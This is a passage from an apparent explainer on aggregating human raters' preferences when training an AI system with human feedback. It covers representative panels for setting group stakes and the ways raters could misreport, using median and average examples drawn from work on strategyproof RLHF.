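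A representative panel with authority over the stakes would fit Coyne's scheme better. Its members would hear evidence about how a missed appeal harms a family, then set K by an equal vote, while raters from each group would supply evidence about what serves that group. Coyne mentions a precedent for this division of work, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body chosen for its representativeness or a similar quality writes a system's principles and an AI model applies them to individual answers. But if claimants are a tenth of the panel, the other members could vote to keep the claimants' stake low. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would object to that. They would derive stakes from a theory of justice instead, which leaves open who chooses the theory.

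### What raters could gain by misreporting

Raters who care how the system behaves have a reason to exaggerate. An honest rater with β = 1 and a gap of 2 picks the answer that suits her 88 percent of the time. If she picks it every time, the gap looks as large as the model allows. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one rater strongly disagrees with the rest. She can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole by pretending to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody.

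A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method does at least k times worse than the best possible system in some cases. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

One proposed compromise is to estimate each rater's reward separately and take the median, with cautious estimates where data are scarce. Under some assumptions about the available answers and the data, raters then gain little by misreporting. Suppose five raters compare two answers, and the gaps between their rewards for the first and the second are −1, −1, −1, −1 and +2. The average is −0.4, so the second answer is better. If the last rater pretends that her gap is +10, the average rises to +1.2 and the first answer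 wins, but the median stays at −1. However, the median would still favor the second answer if her gap really were +10, even though the first would then be better in total.

The two-step rule could use medians within each group, where members' interests are similar and the median loses little, and add up stakes only between groups. Because K is fixed from outside, a group can't gain by exaggerating all its preferences in the same proportion. It can still gain by understating how much it cares about the reference change: if the claimants' raters halved the gap they reported for that change, the scaling would double all their other gaps. The city could make this harder by using several reference changes that nobody could plausibly be indifferent about.

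An individual rater could also do well on the test questions, which earns a high β, and then misreport on the comparisons that matter to them. Or a rater could join a group they don't belong to. For example, a resident who wants short answers could pose as a claimant and help set the reward that K multiplies by 2,000 instead of the one it multiplies by 900. The city would therefore have to check membership against its own records.
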